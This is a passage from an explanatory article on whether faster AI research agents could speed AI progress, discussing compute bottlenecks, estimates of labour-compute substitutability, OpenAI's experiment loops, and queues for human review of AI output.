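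Other commenters questioned how much researchers would gain from thinking longer or in larger groups. One suspected that extra time designing an experiment soon stops helping, because researchers develop judgement mainly by running experiments. Another expected 1,000 research groups to find the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. The author replied that even if λ were only 0.4, 50 times the staff would be worth a 5-fold speedup, on top of the 50-fold speedup each copy already has.

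Fast researchers also leave chips idle for less time. If SlowCorp's staff spend a day deciding what to run next, its GPUs can sit idle for a seventh of the time. One commenter noted that an automated company could use the same GPUs to run its AI researchers while they think, and then to run their experiments. Groq and Cerebras inference systems are somewhat less flexible in this way, since a company buys them mainly to generate tokens.

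### What five AI researchers expected

People who run such experiments also expect them to limit progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered the workforce from Forethought's model, with 30 AI copies per employee, each working at 30 times human speed. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

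They still thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, because better research could extract more from the same chips, but they disagreed about how much more. One thought many people were already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limited further improvement. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, and that abundant labour would help a company find more of them.

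Forethought acknowledges that it found the five through its own contacts, and that their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents did much research work. In the scenario, the company also had enough extra chips to run all the copies, so the researchers didn't have to consider taking chips away from experiments.

### How well can labour replace computing power?

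Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs uses about 10σ% more computing power per employee. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

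A common formula, with equal weights for both inputs and a starting value of 1 for each, is

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows what happens when labour grows and experiment compute stays fixed. In it, a researcher who is 14 times as fast counts as 14 researchers, with no losses from working in parallel.

| σ | Research effort with 14 times the labour | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
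|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 6.1 | 300 | No limit |

The five interviewees considered 900 times the labour, so their range of 2 to 20 implies a σ between 0.5 and a little over 0.9. That would make labour and computing power complements, though not extreme ones. If they also allowed for losses from parallel work, the implied σ would be higher.

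The value of 0.7 comes from American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that complementarity this strong would be enough to make a software-only acceleration die out. Epoch AI used the value as an example because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. A factory's machines may be much harder to replace with labour than a laboratory's experiments.

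Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how computing power per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to chips.

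The result depends almost entirely on what the researchers are assumed to need:

| Input besides labour | Estimated σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The second estimate is effectively zero, since σ can't be negative in this model. It implies that more labour achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

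The estimates disagree because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. If they needed only raw computing power, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But if they needed experiments near the size of their largest models, each experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, and the growing share suggests that labour couldn't replace those experiments.

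The data can't show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changed in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two sources may define experiments differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the error was constant.

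The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes, although 0.89 is not clearly distinguishable from 1.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who included both economists, called the findings inconclusive. They proposed giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and noted that AI agents could make such a trial cheaper by replacing human staff. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026,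 leaves experiment compute to future research.

None of these estimates separates the effect of faster researchers from the effect of more researchers. A trial of fast chips would have to vary the agents' speed while keeping their number and their experiment compute fixed.

### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory whose GPUs are always busy can't run more experiments just because its agents propose them sooner. Suppose it can run 100 equally large experiments a week and its agents propose 200. If the agents become 14 times as fast, they will propose 2,800, but the laboratory will still run 100. Any benefit has to come from choosing better experiments or reducing the GPU time each one needs.

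An agent could design better experiments by reading the relevant literature, looking for flaws in its plan and predicting the result before using any chips. One of Forethought's interviewees counted badly chosen questions as a kind of bug, and expected a significant gain if every experiment avoided them.

With the same compute, a lab can run one large experiment or a hundred that are each a hundredth of the size. Writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it, so fast agents should help most with small experiments. But some methods work only in large models. The interviewees' example was training with human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Small experiments could therefore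 miss some of the most valuable ideas.

**Stopping early.** Agents can watch a run continuously and end it when the results look hopeless. If half of all runs fail, and an agent can recognise each failure a quarter of the way through, the laboratory saves 37.5% of its computing power and can run 1.6 times as many experiments. Some promising runs start badly, however, and an agent may end them by mistake. Generating tokens faster adds little here, because a slower agent can also check a run every few minutes.

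More efficient training code reduces the computing time that every later experiment needs. AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Such gains have a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency can only become twice as fast.

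Agents can also choose work that needs few chips. The interviewees mentioned fine-tuning, better prompts and the software around a model, which all depend more on labour than on computing power. Fast agents would lose less time if they did this work while waiting for large experiments, but the experiments would still take just as long.

### OpenAI's overnight experiments

OpenAI says fast tokens have already changed how its researchers work. According to its August announcement of Ultrafast mode, researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, the company sees this loop "tightening to support multiple iterations during the workday".

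The announcement doesn't describe the experiments, and it gives no figures for how long they took before or after or how many researchers work this way. Faster token generation couldn't have shortened training runs that took all night, but the experiments may have been mostly text generation, such as testing prompts or running a set of agents on a benchmark. The same paragraph mentions searching documents, querying data and summarising information, which fits this explanation. OpenAI was also promoting a new product, so the statement is weak evidence about research in general.

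OpenAI was more cautious in its September report on its own research. It said that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. It called computing power a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

One episode in the report suggests that OpenAI has plenty of other uses for its chips. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If a laboratory can find other work for its chips that quickly, faster agents would mostly add to a long queue of ideas to test.

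### Human review as a second queue

Even if an agent doesn't need a training run, it may have to wait for a person. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Among tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, more than half of those its agents completed successfully in the six months before the report needed at least one human intervention.

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers get busier. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from submission to decision is

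review time ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use)

If a review takes 20 minutes and reviews fill 40% of the reviewer's time, a submission takes 33 minutes on average, including the wait. With twice as many submissions, it takes 100 minutes. With more than 2.5 times as many, the queue keeps growing, so agents working 14 times as fast would soon overwhelm the reviewer.

For more difficult work, such as the tasks in GDPval, experts took about 24 times as long to review GPT-5's output as the model took to produce it. One agent working continuously at that speed would therefore already keep about 24 experts busy, and one working 5.6 times as fast would need about 136.

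*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a software company's output doubled. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, accepted per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

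The company approached its target only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and kept growing with experience. The added pull requests were larger than before, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed a larger share of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. But developers didn't undo or fix accepted changes more often than before.

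So human review didn't stop the company from doubling its output, because it moved much of the reviewing to software. The steady rate of corrections is reassuring, but it includes only the problems that someone noticed during the study. Less careful review could also leave developers with a poorer understanding of their own code, which the correction rate wouldn't show.

The study has other limits. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase AI caused. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable case. The number of pull requests is only a rough measure of useful work.

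The study also didn't test faster token generation or AI research. Output doubled over ten months, which gave the company time to change how it reviewed code. A switch to fast chips could increase the review load within days. Research results may be harder to check automatically than code. A test can show whether a program works, but someone still has to decide whether a small improvement in a small model justifies a large training run.
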